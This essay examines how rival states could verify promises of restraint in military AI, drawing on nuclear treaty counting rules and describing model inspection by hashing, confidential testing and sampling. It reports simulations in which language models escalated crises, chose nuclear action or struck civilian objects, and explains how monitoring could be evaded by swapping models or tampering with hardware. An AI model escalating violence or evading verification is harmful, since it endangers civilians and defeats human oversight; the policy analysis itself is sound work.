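# Model-level versus system-level verification of restraint in military AI

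## What would an inspector have to check?

Verification of military AI means checking whether a state keeps its promises about artificial intelligence in its armed forces. It is part of arms control. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) use that term for any agreement between states that controls the development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons or weapon features.

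So far there is little to verify. In November 2026, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Seven nuclear-armed states have declared that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds that the declarations lack agreed definitions and that there are no active talks on how to enforce them.

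There are concrete reasons to want promises of restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear action on rare occasions.

### The things an inspector could examine

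Restraint means a limit on what military AI will do, or on what its owners will do with it. For example, a program might decline to plan an invasion, or an army might forbid its officers to request such a plan. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party keeps its promise. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts a similar United Nations definition and warns that computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected. The two senses are easy to confuse. In *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs American autonomous weapons, "verification and validation" means American tests of American equipment, without foreign inspectors.

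A treaty also needs a unit of verification, the thing the parties declare, count or open to inspection. Military AI has three main candidates. A model is a trained AI program before anyone connects it to tools, data or people. Its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, determine how it responds. A weapon system is a weapon plus the sensors, computers, links and controls needed to operate it. A command-and-control pipeline is the full sequence of people, software and orders that runs from the first sensor reading to the use of force. Fujimoto and Benz describe how American planners divide the work of command into "sense", "make sense" and "act".

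Experts disagree about where a weapon system ends and a pipeline begins. Under the Pentagon directive, a weapon system is autonomous if an operator only has to switch it on and it can then choose its targets and attack them by itself. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies that test to software. A program that fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and decides when to strike would meet it, so the paper argues that such programs should count as weapon systems in their own right. That may well be sensible for a regulator, but a narrower definition that covers only the physical weapon is more practical for an inspector. A drone can be examined in a hangar, while a pipeline runs through headquarters, data centres and units in the field.

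### An invented strike pipeline

Suppose State A has built the following pipeline for air strikes, and its rival, State B, wants to inspect it.

1. Reconnaissance drones, satellites and radars act as the sensors and collect images and signals.
2. Data-fusion software merges these readings into a single map of vehicles, buildings and people.
3. A nomination model ranks the objects on the map and puts some of them forward as targets.
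4. A planning model, which is a large language model (an AI program that reads and writes text), drafts a strike plan for each target, with a drone, a route, a time and a legal justification.
5. A human approver, an officer at a screen, accepts or rejects the draft.
6. Fire-control software turns an approval into a command to the drone. It serves as a release gate, meaning a component or procedure that must give permission before a weapon can fire.
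7. An armed drone, with a camera and a computer of its own, flies to the target and launches a missile.

The planning model and the nomination model are both models in the sense above. The drone, its missile, the fire-control software, the approver's console and the radio link between them make up a weapon system. The pipeline consists of all seven parts plus the orders governing how State A's officers use them.

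Most of the parts have real counterparts. Ukraine's battlefield software Delta, which CSIS describes, takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and reports that citizens send through chatbots. The Pentagon made its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal program in March 2026. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Israel's Lavender among the command systems already in service. It also lists two that had reached the demonstration stage, Defense Llama from the American company Scale AI and ChatBIT from the Chinese military.

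### Three promises

State A now makes three promises to State B.

"Our model refuses to plan aggression" means that the planning model will decline any request to plan an aggressive attack. The claim covers only how one set of weights responds to one class of requests. It does not cover the nomination model or a human planner who works with pencil and paper.

"This drone cannot fire without a human" is a claim about a weapon system. It means that no chain of events inside the system can end in a launch unless a person has given a command. The claim is strong because "cannot" allows no exceptions, and narrow because "this" limits it to the drone in question. It does not require the person to have understood what the missile would hit.

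The human-decision promise, "Humans decide every use of force", is a claim about every pipeline State A has, covering all weapons on all occasions, and "decide" seems to mean more than pressing a button. Most real government statements on nuclear weapons are of this kind. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States committed in May 2026 to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and for carrying them out. In American usage, a human "in the loop" must select the target and authorise the attack, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop one.

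The three promises are separate commitments, because each can be true while the other two are false.

If only the refusal promise holds in State A, the planning model turns down every request for a surprise attack on State B, but staff officers can still write the plan themselves, as they always used to. Someone can then change a setting in the fire-control software so that a nomination counts as approved if the approver does not respond within thirty seconds, which would allow the drones to attack while the approver is asleep.

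Or suppose that only the drone promise holds. State A's engineers have wired the missile's release to a key that a person must turn for each shot, and no software can bypass it. The planning model, however, will draft an invasion for anyone who asks, and State A has also connected the nomination model to a ground launcher that has no key. The drone matches State A's description, but the launcher kills people whom no human chose as targets. Even without the launcher, an approver could satisfy the drone promise by turning the key every few seconds all night, on nominations there is no time to read, and it is hard to say that this officer decides anything. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the related point that software advising commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out.

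Finally, suppose that only the promise about human decisions holds. Officers study the evidence for every proposed strike, with time to think, and decide themselves whether to order it. The drone can fire without a human because it has an autonomous mode, but standing orders keep that mode switched off. The planning model writes invasion plans on request. State A's leaders read one, approve it and order the attack, and humans decide every use of force in the war that follows.

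Confirming one promise therefore does not confirm the other two. Which promise is worth confirming depends on what State B fears. If it fears an invasion, the human-decision promise gives it very little reassurance, because a human can still order one.

### Absent capabilities and present restraints

The drone promise and the refusal promise also require different kinds of evidence. "Cannot fire" means that a capability is absent, while "refuses to plan" means that the capability is probably present but something keeps the model from using it. A model that can plan a lawful counter-attack has most of the skills needed to plan an unlawful attack.

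Some existing weapons can operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The article's main example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can complete an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. An inspector who took an Altius apart would find a machine capable of autonomous attack, and would have to look for much of the evidence of restraint in operating procedures and the conduct of its crews.

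The Pentagon's definitions contain the same split. An autonomous weapon system *can* select and engage targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An inspector can, at least in principle, check what a weapon is able to do, but can't tell what it is intended to do by examining the airframe.

To show that a capability is absent, an inspector has to search every place where it could be. Mittelsteadt gives the example of a drone that must not use force without a human. The inspector opens the part of the drone that releases the weapon and traces where its instructions come from. If they come only from parts that are open to inspection and free of AI, the inspector can confirm that AI does not control the weapon. But if any can come from a part that the owner keeps closed, the inspector cannot rule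 out AI control, even if that part is harmless.

State A can display a restraint by inviting State B's inspectors to ask its planning model to plan an invasion and watch it refuse. But the demonstration covers only the requests the inspectors thought to make, the copy of the model they were shown, and the day they visited.

Inspectors must also detect a violation in time. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, held that effective verification must detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. State B must therefore be able to detect a violation and respond before it benefits State A. If State A has to redesign its drone before the drone can fire alone, State B may have months or years. If State A only has to change a setting or withdraw an order, State B may have minutes, and no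 schedule of visits will be fast enough. Lamberth and Scharre raise this difficulty about software in general, since a state could update it once the inspectors have left, far faster than it could build another missile.

So where a system lacks a capability, that absence is the better thing to verify. But software can also add the missing capability. A drone that has no targeting model today can get one through an upload if its computer is able to run it.

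### Why a rival state is a hard subject

Governments already check domestic promises about weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic testing, legal review and retesting after a system changes. For certain autonomous weapons, it also requires approval from three senior officials before development begins and another round of approvals before fielding, though officials can request a waiver of this senior review in cases of urgent military need. The department can impose these requirements because it pays the contractors and commands the operators. Companies and their customers can use contracts and courts to enforce promises. Even the February 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons took place under one country's laws.

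State B has no such authority over State A. It depends on the arrangement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, in which the monitored party makes a claim and gives the other side enough access to confirm it. Rivals are especially reluctant to give that access. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that the transparency that reassures one side can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit in a war. State B's experts would have to read the fire-control code to make sure that no setting approves strikes automatically, and they might learn from it how to jam the drone.

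Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations between Washington and Moscow in early 1963 over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

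A rival state also has the means to cheat well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* tells readers to imagine evasion by the most advanced state actors, a much harder test than a careless contractor would pose. The deception also may not have to last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies devices that would enforce rules on how AI chips operate, considers building them into military systems but leaves open how to stop a state from swapping the restricted chip for an unrestricted one when war comes.

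Outside observation is less useful for verifying military AI than it was for missiles. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and an adversary would probably be unable to see what part AI plays in nuclear command and control. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for detecting in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

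Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem for decades and counted launchers because they could not see warheads. Negotiators dealing with State A's pipeline have to choose whether to examine the planning model, the drone with its fire control, or the whole sequence from sensor to missile. They need one that State A would be willing to open to inspection and that would show State B enough to know whether the restraint will hold when it matters.

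## Why did arms control count launchers rather than warheads?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles. It froze the number of launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from) but did not limit the missiles or their warheads. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a study for the U.S. Congress, attributes this choice partly to what each side could monitor.

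Neither government admitted foreign inspectors, so each relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites, radars and other equipment that a state can operate without the other's help. A satellite could photograph a silo under construction or a missile submarine in a shipyard, but not what was behind a silo door or inside a missile's nose cone. Missiles were also hard to count. Lowenthal notes that outsiders could watch raw materials arrive at a factory and workers change shifts, but could not identify the product unless they saw it leave.

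Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) add in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack that would disarm one side. A stored warhead cannot be used in such an attack without a launcher, so launchers were a better proxy than their visibility alone would suggest.

### More warheads on the same launchers

SALT I counted each launcher as one, however many warheads its missile could carry, while both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile. This technology is called MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles". A re-entry vehicle is a cone that protects a warhead from the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. A small final stage, the "bus", releases the cones one after another towards separate targets.

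Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with a single-warhead missile, so it can strike 100 targets. It then replaces every missile with one that carries ten warheads, and now it can strike 1,000. Satellite images still show 100 launchers, and the country has not broken the freeze on launchers.

In the late 1960s the United States had 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles, each holding one warhead. Between 1970 and 1975 it put the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, into 550 of them, raising the total to 2,154 warheads in the same number of silos. The number of warheads per launcher rose even more at sea. Lowenthal lists 320 Poseidon missiles in 1982 with nine or ten warheads each, or about 3,000 in total. By then the United States and the Soviet Union each had roughly 7,500 warheads on their ballistic missiles.

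Rose Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, describes how missiles carrying multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) alarmed both Washington and Moscow. American critics feared that the large Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles could deliver far more warheads than anything in the American force. Moscow had reason to fear an unlimited number of accurate warheads on quiet American submarines. Gottemoeller, who later led the American team that negotiated New START, regards MIRVs as what really drove the reduction talks of the 1980s.

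### Once MIRVed, all MIRVed

SALT II, signed in 1979, still counted launchers but added a counting rule, which assigns a number to an item regardless of what it carries. The SS-18 shows why negotiators wanted such a rule, since some carried one warhead, some eight and some ten. According to Lowenthal, the American side argued that nobody could tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo, so the treaty should assume the highest number.

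Under the *SALT II Text* (1979), if either side had developed and tested a type of launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those for tests and training. This rule became known as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for MIRVed ballistic missiles, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

The evidence came from flight tests. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. Radar could track the re-entry vehicles as they left the bus that carried them. Analysts could therefore tell whether a type of missile had ever released several warheads, even if they could not tell what was in a particular silo.

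At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked too much like silos for MIRVed ones, so a special provision of the treaty counted them all as MIRV launchers. For silos built or converted later, the treaty required design differences visible from outside.

Rules of this kind overstate forces on purpose. A strict version would count every missile as carrying the most warheads it had been tested to release. Lowenthal calculated that in 1982 this would have raised the count for the Minuteman III force from 1,650 warheads to 3,850, and for the SS-18 force from 2,108 to 4,312. A state gains nothing by hiding warheads that the treaty already counts, but it also gains nothing by loading fewer, and Lowenthal warned that strict counting would give both sides a reason to fill every missile.

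The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would observe it as long as the other did. That arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's bases. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and moved on a large truck. It did not cover the SS-25, a single-warhead intercontinental missile that also moved on a truck.

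The SS-20 and SS-25 had first stages that looked alike, both missiles travelled in closed canisters, and the Soviet army moved SS-25s onto some former SS-20 bases. A canister labelled SS-25 might therefore have held an SS-20, but opening an SS-25's canister to check would have exposed a permitted missile to foreign inspectors.

Inspectors identified the missile inside a canister by measuring neutrons, which the plutonium in a warhead emits and which pass through the canister wall. Three warheads at the front of a missile produce a different neutron pattern from one. An inspector held a detector at agreed points along the canister and compared the counts with earlier measurements of known missiles. This showed which missile was inside without revealing how its warheads worked. The method succeeded because inspectors only had to distinguish between two known missiles, each with a known number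 of warheads.

Under the two later treaties, START I and New START, inspectors could also use hand-held neutron detectors (Ifft, 2014, *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*). The INF inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated. Gottemoeller links their end to Russia's later development of a missile that the United States judged to be in breach of the treaty, and to the US withdrawal in 2019.

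### START I and the assumed load

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, but neither side counted the warheads directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied the number of launchers of each type by a warhead count agreed for that type. For most missiles, this was the largest number of warheads with which the owner had tested the type. For the SS-18 it was ten, so the treaty's limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles of that class allowed Moscow to keep 154 SS-18s.

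Inspectors could look at an individual missile, but only to confirm that it carried no more than the assumed number.

Under the rule, the totals included weapons that were no longer deployed. The United States emptied 100 silos between 2005 and 2008 but did not destroy them, so they still counted as loaded. It also rebuilt four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Because the missile compartments remained, each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 absent warheads to the total.

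By contrast, the rules undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more weapons. An American bomber equipped for such missiles counted as ten and could carry 20. The undercount was deliberate, because American negotiators considered bombers less dangerous in a crisis than missiles. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and commanders can recall them. A counting rule can therefore reflect a judgment about which weapons matter most, as well as an estimate of how many there are.

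Missiles on trucks were harder to count than missiles in silos because trucks move. The United States first proposed to ban them, and the Soviet Union refused. START I instead required the parties to record a serial number for each mobile missile, announce its movements between sites, and let foreign inspectors watch the gates of the plant that assembled it. Ifft reports that inspectors at Votkinsk, the Russian assembly plant, checked more than 100,000 road vehicles and 11,000 railcars over the 21 years that the INF Treaty and START I allowed inspections there.

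### New START looked under the nose cone

New START, in force from February 2011, replaced the assumed number of warheads on each missile with a count of the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on it. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Each side declared its totals twice a year, and the other checked a sample. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at a missile, submarine or bomber base at short notice. Their hosts first told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end, which the hosts could cover to hide everything except the number of objects. If the hosts declared that an object, such as a decoy, was not nuclear, the inspectors could check with a neutron detector.

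Suppose that one deployed missile in ten carries an undeclared extra warhead, and that on each visit inspectors check one missile chosen at random from the whole force. One visit has a 10% chance of catching a violation. The chance that ten visits catch at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only one missile in a hundred carries an extra warhead, the chance over ten visits falls to about 10%, so sampling deters widespread cheating but will probably miss a small amount.

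New START went back to a fixed but lower number for bombers, counting each nuclear bomber as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would find none, and the negotiators had to choose an arbitrary number. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists gave a different reason when the two governments announced the treaty in 2010. He reported that the United States had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia would not accept inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Applied to that year's forces, the rule left out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads.

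Some SS-18 missiles carried a single warhead. Each treaty would have counted such a missile differently, because the unit being counted changed from one treaty to the next.

| Treaty | What counted | One SS-18 carrying one warhead |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers | One launcher |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers, by the type's test record | One MIRV launcher |
| START I (1991) | Launchers multiplied by an agreed load | Ten warheads |
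| New START (2010) | Re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles | One warhead |

### Could a conversion be undone?

Counting launchers also requires a rule for when to remove one from the count. Under START I, a party had to destroy it. The party had to dig out a silo to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. To eliminate a bomber, it had to cut off the tail, separate the wings and saw the rest of the fuselage in two.

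New START allowed cheaper and less destructive ways to take launchers out of service. A party could fill a silo with gravel, or remove the hatches and gas generators from a submarine's launch tubes. It could also devise its own method, which it might have to demonstrate but which the other side could not veto.

The United States used this freedom to cut the number of working tubes on each Trident submarine from 24 to 20 and to take some B-52 bombers out of the nuclear role. In February 2018 the Russian foreign ministry objected that it could not confirm that the changes permanently ruled out nuclear use. The United States answered that its procedures were sufficient. But the tubes were still in the submarines and the aircraft still flew, and Russia worried that American technicians might put the missing parts back. A drone would raise the same worry if its owner had only switched off its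 autonomous mode.

The United States had converted five intercontinental missile silos in California into launchers for missile defence interceptors, and Russia feared that it could quickly convert them back. The two sides agreed to leave the five outside the treaty's limits and ban further conversions in either direction. For the four Trident submarines converted to carry cruise missiles, Russia received one demonstration of each boat and up to six later inspections. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union had already promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers that looked like bombers visible features showing that they could not serve as bombers.

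These solutions differ in how long they take to reverse. Sawing up an aircraft settles any dispute over whether it can still be used, but its owner may have wanted to keep it. Changing only a removable part preserves the equipment, but the other side then has to keep inspecting it.

### The warheads in storage

None of these treaties limited warheads in storage. Once a crew removed a warhead from a missile and moved it to a bunker, it no longer counted. Ifft states that no constraint on such warheads has ever existed.

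Arms control counted launchers partly for the same reasons as in 1972. Stored warheads could not be used in a surprise attack, and satellites could not count them. Secrecy was also an obstacle. Gottemoeller writes that neither the United States nor Russia has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities. In the foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* by Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), she also stresses that the United States must grant Russia any access it demands at Russian sites, which could slow American military operations and expose warhead designs.

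Stored warheads matter because a state can put them back on its missiles. Kristensen pointed out in 2010 that the United States had room for many more warheads on its missiles and a large reserve to draw from. Russia also had thousands of spare warheads, but its missiles were already nearly full. Two forces that looked equal under the treaty could therefore have grown at very different speeds after it ended.

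### How an inspector could check a warhead directly

A treaty that counted warheads everywhere would reverse the inspector's task. Ifft explains that under START I and New START, inspectors had to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. To verify that a state is dismantling warheads, they would have to confirm that an object declared to be a warhead is one, rather than just a lump of radioactive material. Otherwise a state could hand over fakes and keep its real warheads.

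An attribute test checks for properties that any warhead should have. Inspectors might ask whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds some minimum. The energies of the gamma rays reveal the type of plutonium, and the timing of the neutrons helps to establish its mass. Mayhew and colleagues describe why the thresholds are difficult to set. Passing a test with a narrow accepted range gives away details of the warhead's design, but a wide range might let other radioactive material pass.

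A template test compares the object with a real warhead of the same type. Inspectors choose a reference warhead, for example at random from the declared stockpile, and record its radiation. Every later item must match that record. This test is harder to fool than one that checks a list of general properties, but it depends on the reference being genuine, and the record contains secrets.

Both tests therefore need an information barrier, a device between the detector and the inspector that analyses the measurements, stores nothing, and shows only a green or red light. But the warhead's owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has built it to show green every time. Researchers have also worked on zero-knowledge protocols, which would prove that an object is a warhead and reveal nothing else about it. Mayhew and colleagues find them promising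 but complex, and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to accept them.

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed an attribute system with an information barrier. No treaty has used one yet. Highly enriched uranium, the other main warhead material, is harder to detect because it gives off little radiation. An inspector may need to fire neutrons at it, which is more intrusive.

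Pomper and colleagues propose to avoid much of this by tracking warheads. Each declared warhead would get a cryptographic "passport" recording its movements, and sensors on warhead-handling equipment and in storage and maintenance buildings would help confirm the entries. The system would show that declared items stay where their owner says they are, but it would not by itself show that they are warheads.

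Undeclared warheads are a problem for all these methods, because even a perfect test of every object in one bunker cannot reveal warheads hidden in another. Ifft does not expect any regime to certify that no hidden weapons exist. Undetected warheads also matter more as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues observe that missing a tenth of an arsenal would change little if it held 4,000 warheads but would matter much more if it held 100.

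### After the inspections stopped

Inspections under New START ended before the treaty did. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia had refused to allow them since 2022. On 28 February 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty. It stopped sending data and notifications but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

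Without inspections, the United States was less certain in 2024 about how many warheads Russia had deployed. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within 1,550 deployed warheads. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded that number during parts of the year. It said satellites and other national means could not supply all the missing information on their own. Even inspections would not have removed every doubt about the precise figure.

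The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast episode by Lewis and Stein, discussed reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and Washington had declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

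By November President Trump was pressing for a three-way treaty. China was resisting, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) lists China's smaller arsenal as one of the issues. Later that month, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The agreement, as reported, states a goal but does not define what a treaty would count.

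### What launcher counting achieved and what it missed

Defenders of the treaties can point to the fall in deployed warheads. Gottemoeller credits START I with reducing them from 12,000 to 6,000 on each side. The limits then fell to about 2,200 under the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and to 1,550 under New START. Each side could watch the other's reductions because missiles and submarine tubes are easy to see and count as they are destroyed. The treaties also made each side's forces more predictable to the other. By late November 2019, the two countries had exchanged 19,128 notifications under New START alone.

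Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 2010 that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START. The Obama administration argued that the United States could respond to any attempt by adding its own warheads. The treaty's defenders did not claim that the count was exact. On their view, it could miss some warheads as long as those warheads could not change the outcome of a war.

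Critics reply that the treaties limited the wrong thing, or limited very little. Kristensen, who supported New START, complained that it did not require either side to destroy any warheads and that its "fake" bomber rule let both sides deploy nearly as many as before. Others told Congress that Russia would have cut its ageing force anyway. The first data exchange partly supported them, since in February 2011 Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below a limit it had seven years to meet. The treaties also left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons.

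The critics are right that cutting deployed warheads did not in itself cut the total number of warheads, but in 1972 launchers were the only things to count that an opponent could check. Neither side would open its bunkers, and decades of later research have not produced a method of counting warheads that any treaty has used.

Launchers were a good proxy for warheads because a warhead needed one to reach its target, and a state could not easily build a silo or a submarine in secret. The proxy weakened when one launcher could carry ten warheads, when launchers became mobile, or when a technician could restore a disabled launcher. Each time, negotiators had to add a counting rule or send inspectors closer to the warhead. Anyone who proposes a launcher equivalent for military AI should expect the same pressure to add rules or inspect more closely.

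## What can checking a model establish?

State B might sensibly check the planning model first, because armed forces use a few large language models for many tasks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American defence initiatives from 2024 and 2025 that use or probably use such models. Their tasks range from summarising intelligence to drafting plans for a theatre of war, but most of the named models come from five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). If a dozen headquarters use the same model, a single check covers that component of all their pipelines.

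Copies of a model with the same weights are also identical, so what inspectors learn about one holds for the others, at least until someone connects them to different systems. By contrast, a New START inspector who counted the warheads on one missile could not be sure how many were on the missile in the next silo.

A restraint trained into a model's weights also applies to every operator, including one who has never heard of the treaty, whereas an order not to plan aggression binds only the officers who receive and obey it. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that states could agree to build models that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this would probably be feasible for the models of the time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

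The choice of model matters. Drinkall ran three models through 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. But LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall argues that a state choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

The argument is weaker for State A's nomination model, which only has to rank objects on a map. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. State A could own hundreds of small models, each with its own weights, and checking one would reveal nothing about the rest.

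### Five steps from declaration to use

A full check of the planning model would go like this.

1. State A declares the model, its version and the computers that run it.
2. State A computes a cryptographic hash of the weights and gives it to State B. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight changes the string, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same one. State A has then committed itself to one set of weights without revealing any of them.
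3. Inspectors send the model forbidden requests, such as planning a surprise attack, and permitted ones, such as planning the defence of a border.
4. If State A agrees, inspectors also examine what happens inside the model as it answers.
5. Special hardware, or a repeat of some of the model's past computations, shows that the weights the inspectors tested are the ones State A is using.

The first two steps need only ordinary software. A hash identifies a model exactly, but it doesn't show how similar two models are. The hash changes if State A rounds off the weights to fit the model on a smaller computer, which may hardly affect its behaviour, and it also changes if State A retrains the model to plan invasions. State B cannot tell a harmless change from a dangerous one from the hash alone, so it has to test the model again after any change.

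Developers and outside evaluators already test models together, but rival states would need a way to do it without revealing their secrets to each other. State A will not hand over its weights, because State B could copy them, and State B will not hand over its test questions, because State A could train the model to answer only those. Baker and colleagues describe Confidential Computing, which is meant to solve this problem. Each side encrypts its material and releases it only to an agreed program on a particular chip. Both can read the program's code beforehand. The chip then runs the program without exposing the weights or the questions, and signs the result so that both sides know where it came from. If the program reports only "pass" or "fail", State B cannot use its questions to extract much else about the model.

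NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of this technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. State A's engineers would have the chip in their own building and as much time as they wanted to work on it. One of the two states would also probably distrust the chip's manufacturer.

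### Proving which model is running

The fifth step is the least developed. Without it, State A could show inspectors a restrained model and use another. There are two main proposals for it.

One relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could hash whatever weights the chip loads and sign the result with a secret key inside the chip. Chip makers normally decide which software to approve, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to give that power to the verifying side. Inspectors would still have to make random visits to check for signs of tampering, unless engineers can make the chip tamper-proof.

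The other proposal is to rerun a sample of the model's requests. State A keeps an encrypted record of every request and answer. Inspectors pick some records at random, rerun the requests through the committed weights on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the answers. Suppose State A secretly used a different model for 1% of its recorded requests, and that model's answers differed from the declared model's. A sample of 300 records would then have a 95% chance of including at least one substitution (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

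The method is harder than that calculation suggests. The same weights can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the two sides would have to control those differences before they could treat a mismatch as cheating. Someone would also first have to build a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. The records would contain State A's war plans, and State A could leave its worst requests out of them. Baker and colleagues would look for such gaps by accounting for all the work that a data centre's chips could have done, but their methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months. The work of a planning model that serves a few hundred officers could fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues think that features on the chips themselves, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, might work at this smaller scale.

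Baker and colleagues also point out that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely. For a check on a model, the weakest part is currently the proof of what is running. A matching hash is of little value if it comes from a computer that State A can tamper with.

### What 3,000 refusals would show

Suppose all of this worked, and the planning model refused all 3,000 forbidden requests. It might still have a small chance, p, of complying with any given forbidden request. The probability of 3,000 refusals in a row is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model complies with at most about one forbidden request in 1,000.

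A rate of 0.1% still allows about ten violations in 10,000 forbidden requests. A model with a true rate ten times lower, 0.01%, would pass the 3,000-request test about 74% of the time, but after passing it would still have a 63% chance of at least one violation over the next 10,000 forbidden requests.

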